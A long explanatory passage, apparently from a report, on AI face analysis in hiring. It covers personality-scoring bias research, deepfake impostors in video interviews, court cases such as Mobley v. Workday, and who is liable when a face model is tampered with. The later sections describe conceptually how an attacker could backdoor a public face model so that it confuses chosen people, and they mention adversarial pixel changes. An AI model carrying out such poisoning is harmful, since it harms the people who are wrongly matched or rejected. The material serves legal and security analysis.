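Retorio replied that such factors count "just like in a normal job interview". That is probably true of human interviewers, but vendors sell this software as a way to remove interviewers' prejudices. Christoph Hohenberger, a co-founder, gave a better answer in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, saying that the software assists people and is "not an automatic filter". Mark Gray, who uses the software at a Danish property company, treats the result as one of many pieces of information and also gives applicants a skills test and a live interview. But a recruiter with 500 applications may use the score to decide which videos to watch, which makes it a filter even if the vendor didn't intend it to be one.

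### How a model learns to judge a room

Computer science undergraduates at Cambridge built a "Personality Machine" to let people try this kind of software. According to the University of Cambridge, arbitrary changes in expression, clothing, lighting and background can give radically different personality readings. The tool is a demonstration and doesn't measure how any actual product performs. Euan Ong, one of the students, called it "a toy version" of the models they believed companies were using.

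Ong explains that such a model learns from pictures of people whose personality scores are already known, and uses any pattern that helps predict those scores. If most of the people labelled "conscientious" happened to sit in bright offices, the model may learn to give brighter pictures higher scores, because nothing in its training marks brightness as irrelevant.

In *Behind the Screens*, Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2025) measured the problem on their own research model. They trained it on a public collection of 10,000 clips of people talking to a camera for 15 seconds. Online workers had compared the clips in pairs, and their choices gave each person a score from 0 to 1 for every trait and for how likely they were to get a job interview. The model therefore learned to predict strangers' first impressions rather than the results of personality tests, and none of the clips came from a real interview.

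The researchers trained versions of the model on different parts of the clips. The table shows how far each version's interview score was, on average, from the score based on the workers' choices:

| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Face, background, sound and words | 0.087 |
| Face only | 0.089 |
| Sound only | 0.105 |
| Words only | 0.120 |

The version that used only words gave almost everyone the same score, about 0.507, so its error of 0.120 is roughly what one would get by ignoring the clips and giving everyone the average. The researchers report 91.3% accuracy for the full model, but the words-only version reaches 88.0% on the same measure. The full model cuts the error by only about a quarter, and the face alone is enough to get nearly all of that improvement. The words might have counted for more in longer clips or with a better-trained text model.

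### Changing the face and keeping the words

Mujtaba and Mahapatra then used an image generator to alter the faces, leaving the voices and words as they were. They made men look like women, Black people look white, and people aged 40 or over look younger. To simulate hiring, they selected the 200 people with the highest interview scores and calculated

disparate impact = (share of the altered group selected) / (share of the comparison group selected)

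A value of 1 means that both groups did equally well. American regulators have traditionally treated a value below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. For the "before" figures, the researchers had the generator redraw each face without changing its apparent sex, race or age, so that redrawing alone would not explain the difference.

| Group and change | Face-only model, before | Face-only model, after | Full model, before | Full model, after |
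|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men made to look like women | 0.29 | 3.31 | 0.44 | 1.80 |
| Black people made to look white | 0.29 | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| People aged 40 or over made to look younger | 0 | 0.61 | 1.12 | 0.36 |

With the face-only model, men were selected at 29% of the women's rate before the change and at more than three times the women's rate after it. If the model had responded only to apparent sex, the two rates should have been about equal after the change. The generator probably also altered something else that raises the model's scores, such as by smoothing the skin or making the expression more pleasant.

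The evidence of bias is therefore more mixed than the face-only figures suggest. In the full model, changing apparent race made little difference, and making people look younger reduced their chances. The age results are especially uncertain because the test included only 226 clips of people aged 40 or over. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 200 because it showed strong disparities, and these shrank as more people were selected. Still, the experiment shows that changing the face alone can move somebody across a hiring cut-off.

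### Why such a score is invalid and easy to manipulate

A personality test is valid if its score reflects the trait it is meant to measure. Adding a bookshelf to a recording does not change how neurotic the person is, so if the score changes, at least one of the two scores must be wrong.

Psychologists describe this problem with a quantity called reliability:

reliability = (variance due to real differences between people) / (total variance in the scores)

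Suppose that real differences between applicants give the scores a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points, and that lighting, clothes and backgrounds independently add variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so each source contributes a variance of 100. The reliability, which is the share of the variance that comes from real differences, is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. The correlation between the score and anything else, including job performance, can then be at most √0.5, or about 0.71. The correlation with job performance could reach that limit only if the trait being scored predicted performance perfectly, and no personality trait comes close.

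Removing the room's influence would make the score more reliable, but not necessarily valid. A model could give the same face the same score every time and still base that score on the shape of the jaw. The Cambridge researchers Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth compare some of these products to physiognomy, the discredited belief that facial features reveal character.

Manipulation is easy for the same reason. The printed glasses that fooled face recognition in 2016 needed a pattern calculated for a particular model, but an applicant who wants a better personality score can put up a virtual background without knowing anything about the model. A recruiter would have no reason to object to the background, and tidying the room before an interview is hardly dishonest.

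Small gains in score matter most when an employer selects very few people. In the study by Mujtaba and Mahapatra, the full model gave white people an average interview score of 0.520, with a standard deviation of 0.112. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2.0% of them would pass a cut-off of 0.75. An applicant who could add 0.05 to their score would raise their chance of passing from about 2.0% to about 5.4%. Groups with slightly lower scores are also much less likely to pass. Black people averaged 0.472, with a standard deviation of 0.102, so only about 0.3% would pass.

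Nobody is likely to discover that a video score was wrong. In a police search, fingerprints or an alibi can contradict a false match. But an employer has no record of an applicant's true conscientiousness to check the score against, and it never sees how the people it rejected would have done the job.

An applicant who can submit altered video could in principle also calculate changes to individual pixels that raise the score, as researchers have done with face recognition. No one appears to have published such an attack on a face-scoring product that employers use. The Bavarian test comes closest because it used a commercial product, but the reporters were looking for factors that changed the score and did not try to get anyone hired.

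### What vendors dropped and what the EU bans

HireVue, the longest-running company in this market, stopped using AI to analyse applicants' video after an external audit, according to *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022). The company kept software that analyses keywords in applicants' answers. As of October 2022, Retorio and myInterview were still selling video analysis.

Removing facial analysis does not by itself make a score valid. A reporter for MIT Technology Review applied for an invented office job through myInterview and answered every question by reading aloud a German Wikipedia article about psychometrics. The software rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the test applicants. Its transcript turned her German into meaningless English. A psychologist working with the company said the software had judged her personality from her voice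 instead of her words.

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned the sale and use of AI that infers emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job applicants as well as employees. The ban covers emotions and intentions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from the written text of an answer. Software may detect that an applicant is smiling, but it may not infer from the smile that they are happy. The ban does not cover verifying an applicant's identity.

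Software that claims to measure personality traits such as conscientiousness is not clearly banned, because these are lasting traits rather than emotions. The ban probably does apply if the software infers the traits from emotions it first reads in the face. Other recruitment software falls into the Act's "high-risk" class and must meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight.

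Illinois took a lighter approach in a law that came into force in January 2020. Employers there may use AI to assess video interviews, but they must tell applicants what general types of characteristics it evaluates. That gives applicants some warning, though those told only that it evaluates "facial expressions" would not learn that lighting can affect their scores.

### How a false face enters a video call

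An impostor in a video interview has an advantage over an intruder at a door, because the impostor controls the computer between the camera and the interviewer. Face-swapping software finds the impostor's face in each frame, draws another face with the same position and expression, and blends it into the picture. The video-call program receives the result as if it came from an ordinary webcam, which makes this an injection attack.

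Ordinary spoof detection looks for a paper edge or screen glare, which a face-swapped video doesn't have. The impostor can also blink or turn their head when asked, and the false face will make the same movement.

An employer can look for faults in the video, such as skin that changes shade as the person moves or sound that is out of step with the lips. Detection software trained on such faults has the same weakness as software that detects morphs, because a new generator may leave different traces. An employer can also use an app that tries to confirm that the video comes directly from the device's camera. This works whatever the false face looks like, but somebody who controls the device may be able to defeat the app.

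Face recognition can compare the applicant with an identity document, but the result is reliable only if the document is genuine. If an impostor submits a forged passport showing the false face, the software will correctly report a match. The same problem arises in building access when the gallery contains an intruder's photograph under an employee's name.

Many impostors do not need a false face. An applicant can use a stolen name with their own face if the employer never checks an identity document, or pay a more skilled friend to take the interview. Comparing the person who starts work with the recorded interview would reveal that a friend took it, but would not reveal a stolen name, because the same person appears both times.

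### Documented impostors and doubtful percentages

*Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters* (Morse, 2025) describes an interview recorded and published by Dawid Moczadło, a co-founder of the software company Vidoc Security Lab. The applicant's voice and picture did not quite match, and the shading on his skin shifted as he moved. Moczadło asked him to hold a hand in front of his face, which can disrupt a face swap, but the applicant refused.

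Jason Rebholz, who runs an AI security company and had spent years researching deepfakes, came closer to being fooled. ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026) recounts that the applicant was reluctant to turn on the camera, had unnaturally smooth skin and seemed to have a green screen reflected in his glasses. Rebholz still hesitated because he feared rejecting a real person. Detection software later confirmed that the video was fake. In both cases, the impostor was trying to deceive a person, and nothing suggests that the company was using face recognition.

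The most serious known schemes involve North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs abroad under false identities. In December 2024, American prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that allegedly raised at least $88 million in six years. The prosecutors also accused some workers of threatening to publish employers' confidential information unless the employers paid. Accomplices can hide where such workers are by running "laptop farms", houses full of company computers that people abroad control over the internet. According to Morse, the charges concern false identities, not face-swapping, so the $88 million does not measure what deepfakes have cost.

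Estimates of how common such applicants are come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. Pindrop, which makes fraud detection software, advertised for a senior software developer and said about 100 of its 827 applicants had used fake identities. A well-paid technical job is probably much more attractive to impostors than an average vacancy. The figure also includes false identities of every kind, even those Pindrop could spot without seeing a face.

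A survey by Resume Genius, a careers website, found that about 17% of hiring managers had encountered applicants who used deepfakes in video interviews. The share of applicants who used them could be much lower. If each manager had interviewed 100 people and 17% of managers had met one impostor, the rate among applicants would be 0.17%. Some managers may also have mistaken a bad connection for a deepfake, while others will have failed to notice a convincing one.

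Counts of incidents are more useful, though they do not give a rate. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike responded to more than 300 incidents linked to one North Korean group, and over 40% of them involved IT workers hired under false identities. Amazon has blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants, according to ThaiCERT. These numbers are large enough to justify checks on remote staff with access to money or source code, but they do not justify treating every applicant with poor video quality as a suspect.

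### What stricter checks cost honest applicants

Suppose that a detector catches 90% of impostors and wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants. The share of its alarms that are right depends heavily on how many impostors apply:

| Impostors among 1,000 applicants | Impostors flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 20 | 31% |
| 120, close to Pindrop's figure | 108 | about 18 | 86% |

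An employer who believes the vendor's figure will therefore trust the detector's alarms far more than an employer who expects one impostor per hundred applicants. If the lower estimate is right, most of the applicants an employer rejects because of an alarm are honest.

Informal warning signs have the same problem. Moczadło told Morse that his company used to give people the benefit of the doubt in case their camera was broken, but now ends the interview if the real camera is off. Recruiters also learn to distrust LinkedIn profiles with few connections or little activity, but many people looking for their first job have profiles like that. In its report, ThaiCERT urges organisations to trust their instincts over politeness. That advice might have helped Rebholz, but interviewers may also react instinctively to an accent or an unfamiliar name, particularly if they have been told to watch for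 foreigners.

Automated identity checks also make mistakes, and they are likely to make more with a webcam in a dim bedroom than with the kiosks in NIST's tests. An applicant who has a facial injury or cannot raise a hand to their face may fail a test that other applicants pass in seconds. Unlike the Uber Eats courier whose account was suspended, a rejected applicant may not know there was a face check to dispute.

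Employers can reduce the harm from false flags by checking identity late in the hiring process. The detector above would wrongly flag about 20 honest people if employers screened all 1,000 applicants, but fewer than one on average if they screened only 20 finalists. Interviewers would waste some time on impostors, but impostors cannot copy source code until the company hires them and gives them access.

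A flagged finalist should also get another way to prove who they are, such as visiting an office. Moczadło pays applicants to work at his company for at least one full day before he hires them. This gives him strong evidence of their identity, and he also learns something about their work, though he concedes that not every employer can afford it. If an employer makes applicants pay for their own travel, honest people bear the cost of the fraud, and those who live furthest away pay the most.

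### Deyerler v. HireVue: is a scored face biometric data?

Six people in Illinois sued HireVue in January 2022 under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. They alleged that its interview software had collected their facial geometry without the consent and public data-retention policy that the law requires. HireVue replied that nine of the ten interviews in the suit had collected no visual data, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). A former executive later said that only one of the six people had taken an interview with the company's assessment software, an optional extra that most customers did not use.

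In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let most of the case continue. Judge Jeremy C. Daniel considered the executive's statement when deciding whether an Illinois court could hear the case, but not when deciding whether the complaint described a valid claim, because that decision had to rest on the plaintiffs' account alone.

According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, HireVue also argued that a scan does not count as a biometric identifier unless it is used to identify someone. The judge disagreed because the law expressly lists face geometry. On this reading, software that only scores a face must meet the same privacy rules as software that recognises one. But he dismissed the claim that HireVue had unlawfully profited from the plaintiffs' biometric data, because selling software is not the same as selling the data it collects.

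In November 2025, HireVue lost another attempt to have the case dismissed. Two months later, the three remaining applicants dropped it in a joint filing with the company, as Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports. As a result, no court decided whether HireVue had collected their face data or broken the law.

### Baker v. CVS Health: an interview as a lie detector

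Massachusetts forbids employers to make applicants take a lie detector test. In 2023, an applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS under that law because its video interview platform scored people on qualities including "reliability, honesty, and integrity". The court denied CVS's motion to dismiss the claim. According to Brenner, a lawyer who represents employers, the parties then reached an individual settlement. Several other applicants have since filed similar suits.

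Advertising a score for honesty makes a vendor's product more attractive to employers, but the case showed that it also creates a legal risk, because it makes the product sound like the kind of test that Massachusetts bans. CVS settled, so the courts have not ruled on whether the product is such a test. *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, by Creel and Rynarzewska, argues that quiet settlements encourage further suits by showing lawyers that such claims have value. The best-known American case about hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, is ongoing, but it concerns the screening of applications, not faces.

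### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, civil rights groups filed a complaint on behalf of D.K., a Deaf and Indigenous woman who had worked seasonal jobs at the software company Intuit since 2019. Her supervisor had encouraged her to apply for a promotion, and Intuit required an interview on HireVue's platform. According to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025), the platform used automatic speech recognition, which works less well for many deaf speakers and for people with unfamiliar accents.

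The complaint alleges that D.K. asked for captions written by a person and that Intuit refused. She did not get the job, and her feedback included advice to "practice active listening".

ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) accuses Intuit and its supplier HireVue of violating federal and Colorado laws against disability and race discrimination. The complaint concerns speech and access to the interview, so it is not evidence that software misjudged the complainant's face. Intuit denies the allegations, and HireVue says Intuit did not use an AI assessment in the interview, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*. ACLU filed the complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Colorado Civil Rights Division, and neither appears to have announced a decision.

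HireVue has responded to both D.K. and most of the Deyerler plaintiffs that the software they complained about never assessed them. The company may well be right, since its interview platform works without the assessment software. But an applicant who sees only the questions and a recording of their own face is unlikely to know whether software is scoring them.

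## Which party answers for a compromised model

Suppose that an attacker edits the last layer of a public face model and uploads the altered copy as an improved version. An integrator sees that the copy does well on standard tests and builds it into a product, which it sells to a police force, a landlord and an employer. Each customer's system then gets one person wrong:

- Carl looks a little like a robber, and the altered model gives the two men almost the same embedding. A police search puts Carl first, and officers arrest him and hold him for three days.
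- Dina rents a flat. The model confuses her with a burglar, so the front door opens for him. He injures her and breaks her laptop.
- Evan applies for a job. The model no longer recognises two pictures of Evan as the same person, so the employer's identity check rejects him as an impostor.

The example assumes that the attacker also persuaded the integrator to choose this copy. The developer published the clean original for free and had no part in the change.

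No court is known to have decided a case like this. The answers below apply existing rules by analogy, and American rules vary by state.

### The attacker, if anyone can find them

All three victims have their strongest legal claim against the attacker, who meant to cause the errors. Dina can also sue the burglar. But an attacker who works through an anonymous account may never be identified, may live abroad and may have no money. Liability insurance usually excludes deliberate harm, so a victim who wins may still collect nothing.

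Liability changes a little if the attacker worked for the integrator. Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. Sabotage for a private purpose usually falls outside that rule, but the victims could still argue that the integrator supervised its staff carelessly.

### Negligence and somebody else's crime

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

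B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution works only some of the time, P should be the reduction in probability that it achieves.

The integrator could have compared the last layer of the copy with that of the original. Suppose this check costs $500 in engineer time and catches 80% of harmful alterations. Suppose also that one copy in 5,000 has such an alteration, and that the resulting harm across all customers averages $5 million. The check then saves an average of 0.8 × $5 million / 5,000, or $800, which is more than it costs, so skipping it is careless. If only one copy in 50,000 is altered, the saving falls to $80 and skipping the check is reasonable. Nobody knows the real rate, so each side could find an expert to support its case. The integrator could also argue that few companies make such checks,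 but courts do not accept common practice as a complete defence.

The integrator could also blame the attacker. Courts once tended to hold that a third party's crime broke the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm, but they now generally make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord responsible after an intruder attacked a tenant in a shared hallway, because the landlord knew of earlier crimes and had let security lapse. Possible tampering is the main reason to check where a model came from, so the attacker's crime should not excuse an integrator that did not check.

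The developer has a much stronger defence, because it published a sound model and could not control what strangers did with copies. A victim could sue over its failure to sign its files, but that claim would be weak because the integrator knowingly chose a different version, so a signature would have made no difference. The victim would have a stronger claim if the attacker had guessed a weak password and replaced the file on the developer's account.

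Whether a victim can recover damages for negligence also depends on the kind of harm. Courts readily award damages for bodily injuries like Dina's. Evan has lost only a chance to earn money, and American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss when the parties are strangers. Carl's loss of liberty is neither a bodily injury nor merely financial, and courts have little precedent for making a software supplier pay for it.

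### Whether an altered model is a defective product

Under American product liability law, a victim may not have to prove carelessness. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle or a badly welded bicycle frame does, however careful the maker was. An altered model fits this rule well, because the integrator meant to sell software that distinguishes authorised people from intruders, and the altered software departs from that design. The integrator cannot defend itself by showing that a supplier or a stranger introduced the fault before the sale.

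If somebody replaced the model file after installation, the product was in good order when it left the integrator. Dina would then have to show a design defect, such as the terminal accepting new model files without checking who sent them.

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a tool for scoring defendants' risk before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was neither a tangible object nor distributed commercially. Dina has an easier case because the integrator sold the landlord a physical door terminal. The police bought an online search service, which is closer to the tool in *Rodgers*, although they paid for it. Product liability also mainly covers injury and property damage, so it offers Evan little help even if the software counts as a product.

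### Contracts that move the loss

Suppliers have long used contracts to avoid paying for wrong matches. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a Georgetown Law report, describes an agreement between the supplier FaceFirst and a public agency in San Diego. FaceFirst advertised 95% accuracy, but the agreement gave no warranty that its face recognition was accurate or reliable.

Large online services use broader terms. Amazon provides Rekognition "as is" under its standard cloud agreement, which, with some exceptions, caps Amazon's liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Suppose the landlord has a similar contract with the integrator, pays it $20,000 a year, and settles with Dina for $300,000. Even if the integrator accepts that its product was at fault, the landlord can recover at most $20,000 and must cover the other $280,000. Many contracts also require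 the customer to reimburse the supplier if outsiders sue over the customer's use of the product, so the landlord could have to pay the integrator's costs as well as its own.

Such terms bind only the parties that agreed to them. Dina never signed the integrator's contract, so it cannot take away her right to sue the integrator for her injuries. The contract matters to her mostly if one of the two companies is insolvent, or if the cap leaves the integrator with little reason to check its models.

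### Carl and the police

Courts judge whether an arrest was constitutional by what the officers knew at the time, so a hidden fault in the software helps the officers' defence more than Carl's claim. The Supreme Court considered a similar mix-up in *Baker v. McCollan* (1979). Linnie McCollan's brother had obtained a driving licence in Linnie's name with his own photograph on it, so a warrant meant for the brother named Linnie. A sheriff's office held Linnie over a New Year weekend until officers compared him with the picture on file. The Court rejected his constitutional claim because the warrant was valid and the detention lasted only a few days, though it suggested that a much longer detention might be unconstitutional.

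Carl's best argument is that the police relied on the match alone. The refusal to dismiss *Osorio v. Kilmer* suggests that this argument can overcome an officer's qualified immunity, and it works whether the false match was accidental or caused by an attack. If the police found other evidence that seemed to confirm the match, Carl will probably lose even though he is innocent.

Carl could also sue the force under state law for buying untested software. Many states limit damages against public bodies or protect their policy decisions from lawsuits, and a court might treat the choice of software as one of those decisions. The integrator has no such immunity of its own, but people can generally bring constitutional claims for damages only against those who act for the state. Carl would therefore need one of the uncertain negligence or product claims.

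### Dina and the landlord

Under *Kline*, a landlord in Dina's position may have to take reasonable steps to protect tenants from foreseeable intruders. The landlord cannot inspect the model, but it could have tested whether the terminal told tenants apart. That test would have missed this fault because the burglar was not a tenant. A landlord that bought from a reputable company and maintained the door was probably not careless. Its defence would be weaker if it had ignored reports of strangers walking in, or dismissed the night guard because the salesman said that nobody could fool the new lock.

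### Evan, the employer and Mobley v. Workday

American employers may generally reject an applicant for a mistaken reason, unless the law forbids that reason, as it does race, sex, age or disability. Evan may still have a claim under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that compile reports on applicants to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", whatever the applicant's race or age. It is uncertain whether an automated face check counts as such a report.

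If the fault involves discrimination on a forbidden ground such as race, age or disability, the leading case on whether a software supplier is liable is *Mobley v. Workday*. The software in that case screens job applications without using facial recognition. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

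Workday argued that it sells software and is not an employer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2024), Judge Rita Lin gave both sides a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly supplies a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does this. She asked whether anybody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable.

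In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that nobody would be liable under Workday's reading of the statutes. She avoided that result by relying on their definition of "employer", which includes an employer's agents. A company becomes an agent when employers hand over to it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program performs it. A spreadsheet company is not an agent if an employer uses its program to sort applicants by age, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

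The order was only a partial win for Mobley. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the case law, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. The disparate impact claims survived. They require no intent, only a practice that significantly disadvantages a protected group and that the defendant cannot justify.

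In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Four people who had already joined told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that they had applied for hundreds of jobs and been rejected nearly every time. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that a month earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order did not end private suits such as Mobley's, but it makes government help less likely.

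The 2026 rulings have mostly favoured the applicants on legal questions and Workday on access to evidence. In March, Lin held that applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. HR Dive reports that she rejected an argument based on Congress's failed attempts to amend that law. She also dismissed the disability claim of an applicant with cancer and asthma. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, explains that the complaint contained nothing to suggest the software could detect those illnesses.

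On 29 May, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege covered the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants also wanted records of how other people had fared. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the court found that Workday did not control those records because its contract makes customers their owners. Some customers had told the applicants to ask Workday. The magistrate judge did order Workday to produce its workforce diversity reports, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

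Lin ruled for the applicants again on 22 June, this time under California law. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. As Maatman and colleagues explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she held that an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. She also allowed applicants living outside California to sue over decisions that Workday's software allegedly made from its headquarters in the state. The applicants brought back their disability claim, newly alleging that software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

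None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates. They decide who can be a defendant and what the applicants may try to prove.

### How far the judge's hypothetical fits a backdoor

Like a backdoored model, Lin's imaginary tool contains a hidden rule triggered by a particular trait, and the employer sees only ordinary rejections. Her reasoning would apply almost unchanged to an integrator that had itself planted a backdoor against Black applicants, provided that employers had let the product reject people. An identity check that automatically ends an application probably meets that condition. One that shows a recruiter a similarity score and leaves the decision to them is closer to the spreadsheet.

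In the worked example, however, the integrator knows no more than the employer. Only the attacker has any intent, and the attacker is nobody's agent because no employer delegated anything to them. Lin closed a gap between employer and vendor, but the same gap exists between the vendor and whoever tampered with its supplies.

Disparate impact law fills part of this gap because it requires no intent. Suppose 200 Black applicants and 800 others take the identity check, and the altered model wrongly fails 60 of the Black applicants and nobody else. The pass rates are 70% and 100%, so their ratio is 0.70, below the regulators' traditional warning level of 0.8. Those 60 people could sue the employer for using the check and, on Lin's reasoning, the integrator as its agent. Now suppose the model fails only Evan, who is Black. The ratio is 199/200, or 0.995, so he has no case under discrimination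 law, which was never meant to address harm caused by an attacker's grudge against one person.

An integrator that discovers the backdoor and keeps selling the product might still escape a claim of intentional discrimination, since Lin required more than awareness. The same knowledge would be very damaging in a negligence case.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main rule on model tampering in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, "model poisoning" of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. An integrator that sells a system under its own name is usually its "provider" and must meet these requirements.

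The phrase "where appropriate" is vague, and a successful attack does not by itself prove a breach. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the rule as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and discusses the difficulty of putting that into practice. Article 15 also describes poisoned components as "used in training". An integrator that installed the altered model without training it further might argue that this wording does not cover its case, though the broader duty of resilience probably does.

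Only some face systems are high-risk under the Act, and the police search is clearly one of them. The Act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be, so Evan's identity check qualifies only if it also counts as filtering job applications. A door reader that tenants deliberately look at is probably not high-risk, because the relevant category covers identifying people remotely without their active involvement. Dina would get more help from the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. It lists biometric access readers among the products that need closer assessment, and its main duties apply from December 2027.

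The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late:

| Systems | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Biometric, policing and recruitment uses that the Act lists as high-risk | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
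| Systems already on the market for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An altered model sold to a European police force today could therefore remain outside these rules for more than three years. The Omnibus also changed who must help the provider. Component suppliers must normally agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs, but the European Union exempts those who publish components, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free and open-source licence. A public face model fits that exemption, so the integrator has to investigate it without any right to the developer's help.

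Deployers have their own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its performance, keep its logs and report risks. A police force that treats every match as conclusive would probably break these rules, but even a force that follows them could arrest the wrong person.

The EU AI Act relies on regulators and fines, and gives victims no right to damages. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove fault and causation in national courts, including when AI violated their fundamental rights. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments failed to agree.

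### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has updated its rules on defective products. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault.

The new rules' security provisions fit the worked example well. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, so the integrator could not reduce its own by blaming the attacker or the burglar. A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

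It could still argue that the scientific knowledge available at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, though some member states may exclude this defence. The defence looks weak because researchers described this kind of alteration in 2023, and comparing the copy with the original would probably have revealed it.

The developer would not be liable, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Even a commercial developer could argue that its model was sound when published. The integrator that built the free model into a product remains liable. The landlord is liable under the directive only if it imported or substantially modified the terminal. Otherwise, Dina would have to sue it under national law.

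The directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used for work. Dina can claim for her injuries and her personal laptop. Carl cannot claim for three days in a cell unless they caused a medically recognised psychological injury, and Evan cannot claim for the job. The preamble names purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination as harms that do not trigger liability on their own. It does not mention loss of liberty, but the directive's closed list of compensable damage does not include it.

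Carl and Evan may do better under data protection law, which compensates both financial and non-material harm. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation holding the data must prove its precautions were appropriate, and that a criminal's involvement does not by itself excuse it. A successful attack does not automatically prove poor security. Evan's employer would have to explain why it let software reject him without anyone looking at the pictures. Carl would rely on the separate data protection rules for police, which also allow compensation.

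### Developer or deployer

The main argument for making the companies that build the technology pay is that they can find the fault most cheaply. In the negligence example, the integrator could compare the two files once for $500. If it had 200 customers and each made the same comparison, they would spend $100,000 in total, and most could not open the file anyway. A builder can also spread the cost of rare accidents over its customers through its prices or insurance. If it never has to pay for these accidents, it gains little from looking for a fault that its customers cannot see.

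Defenders of the developers answer that tests cannot find every backdoor, especially when nobody knows whom it targets. A developer that gives a model away has no income from it to cover compensation for a stranger's arrest. If the law made such developers pay, some would stop publishing their models, and fewer outsiders could then examine face models for faults.

There is also a strong case for holding the deployer liable. The police force chose to use the match in its investigation, and only its officers could check where Carl was on the day of the robbery. That check would have protected him whether the false match came from an altered model, a poor photograph or a chance resemblance. If suppliers paid for every wrongful arrest, police would have less reason to check. Yet a deployer can take every reasonable precaution and still be deceived, as the landlord was, and public bodies often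 have immunities that leave the victim without compensation.

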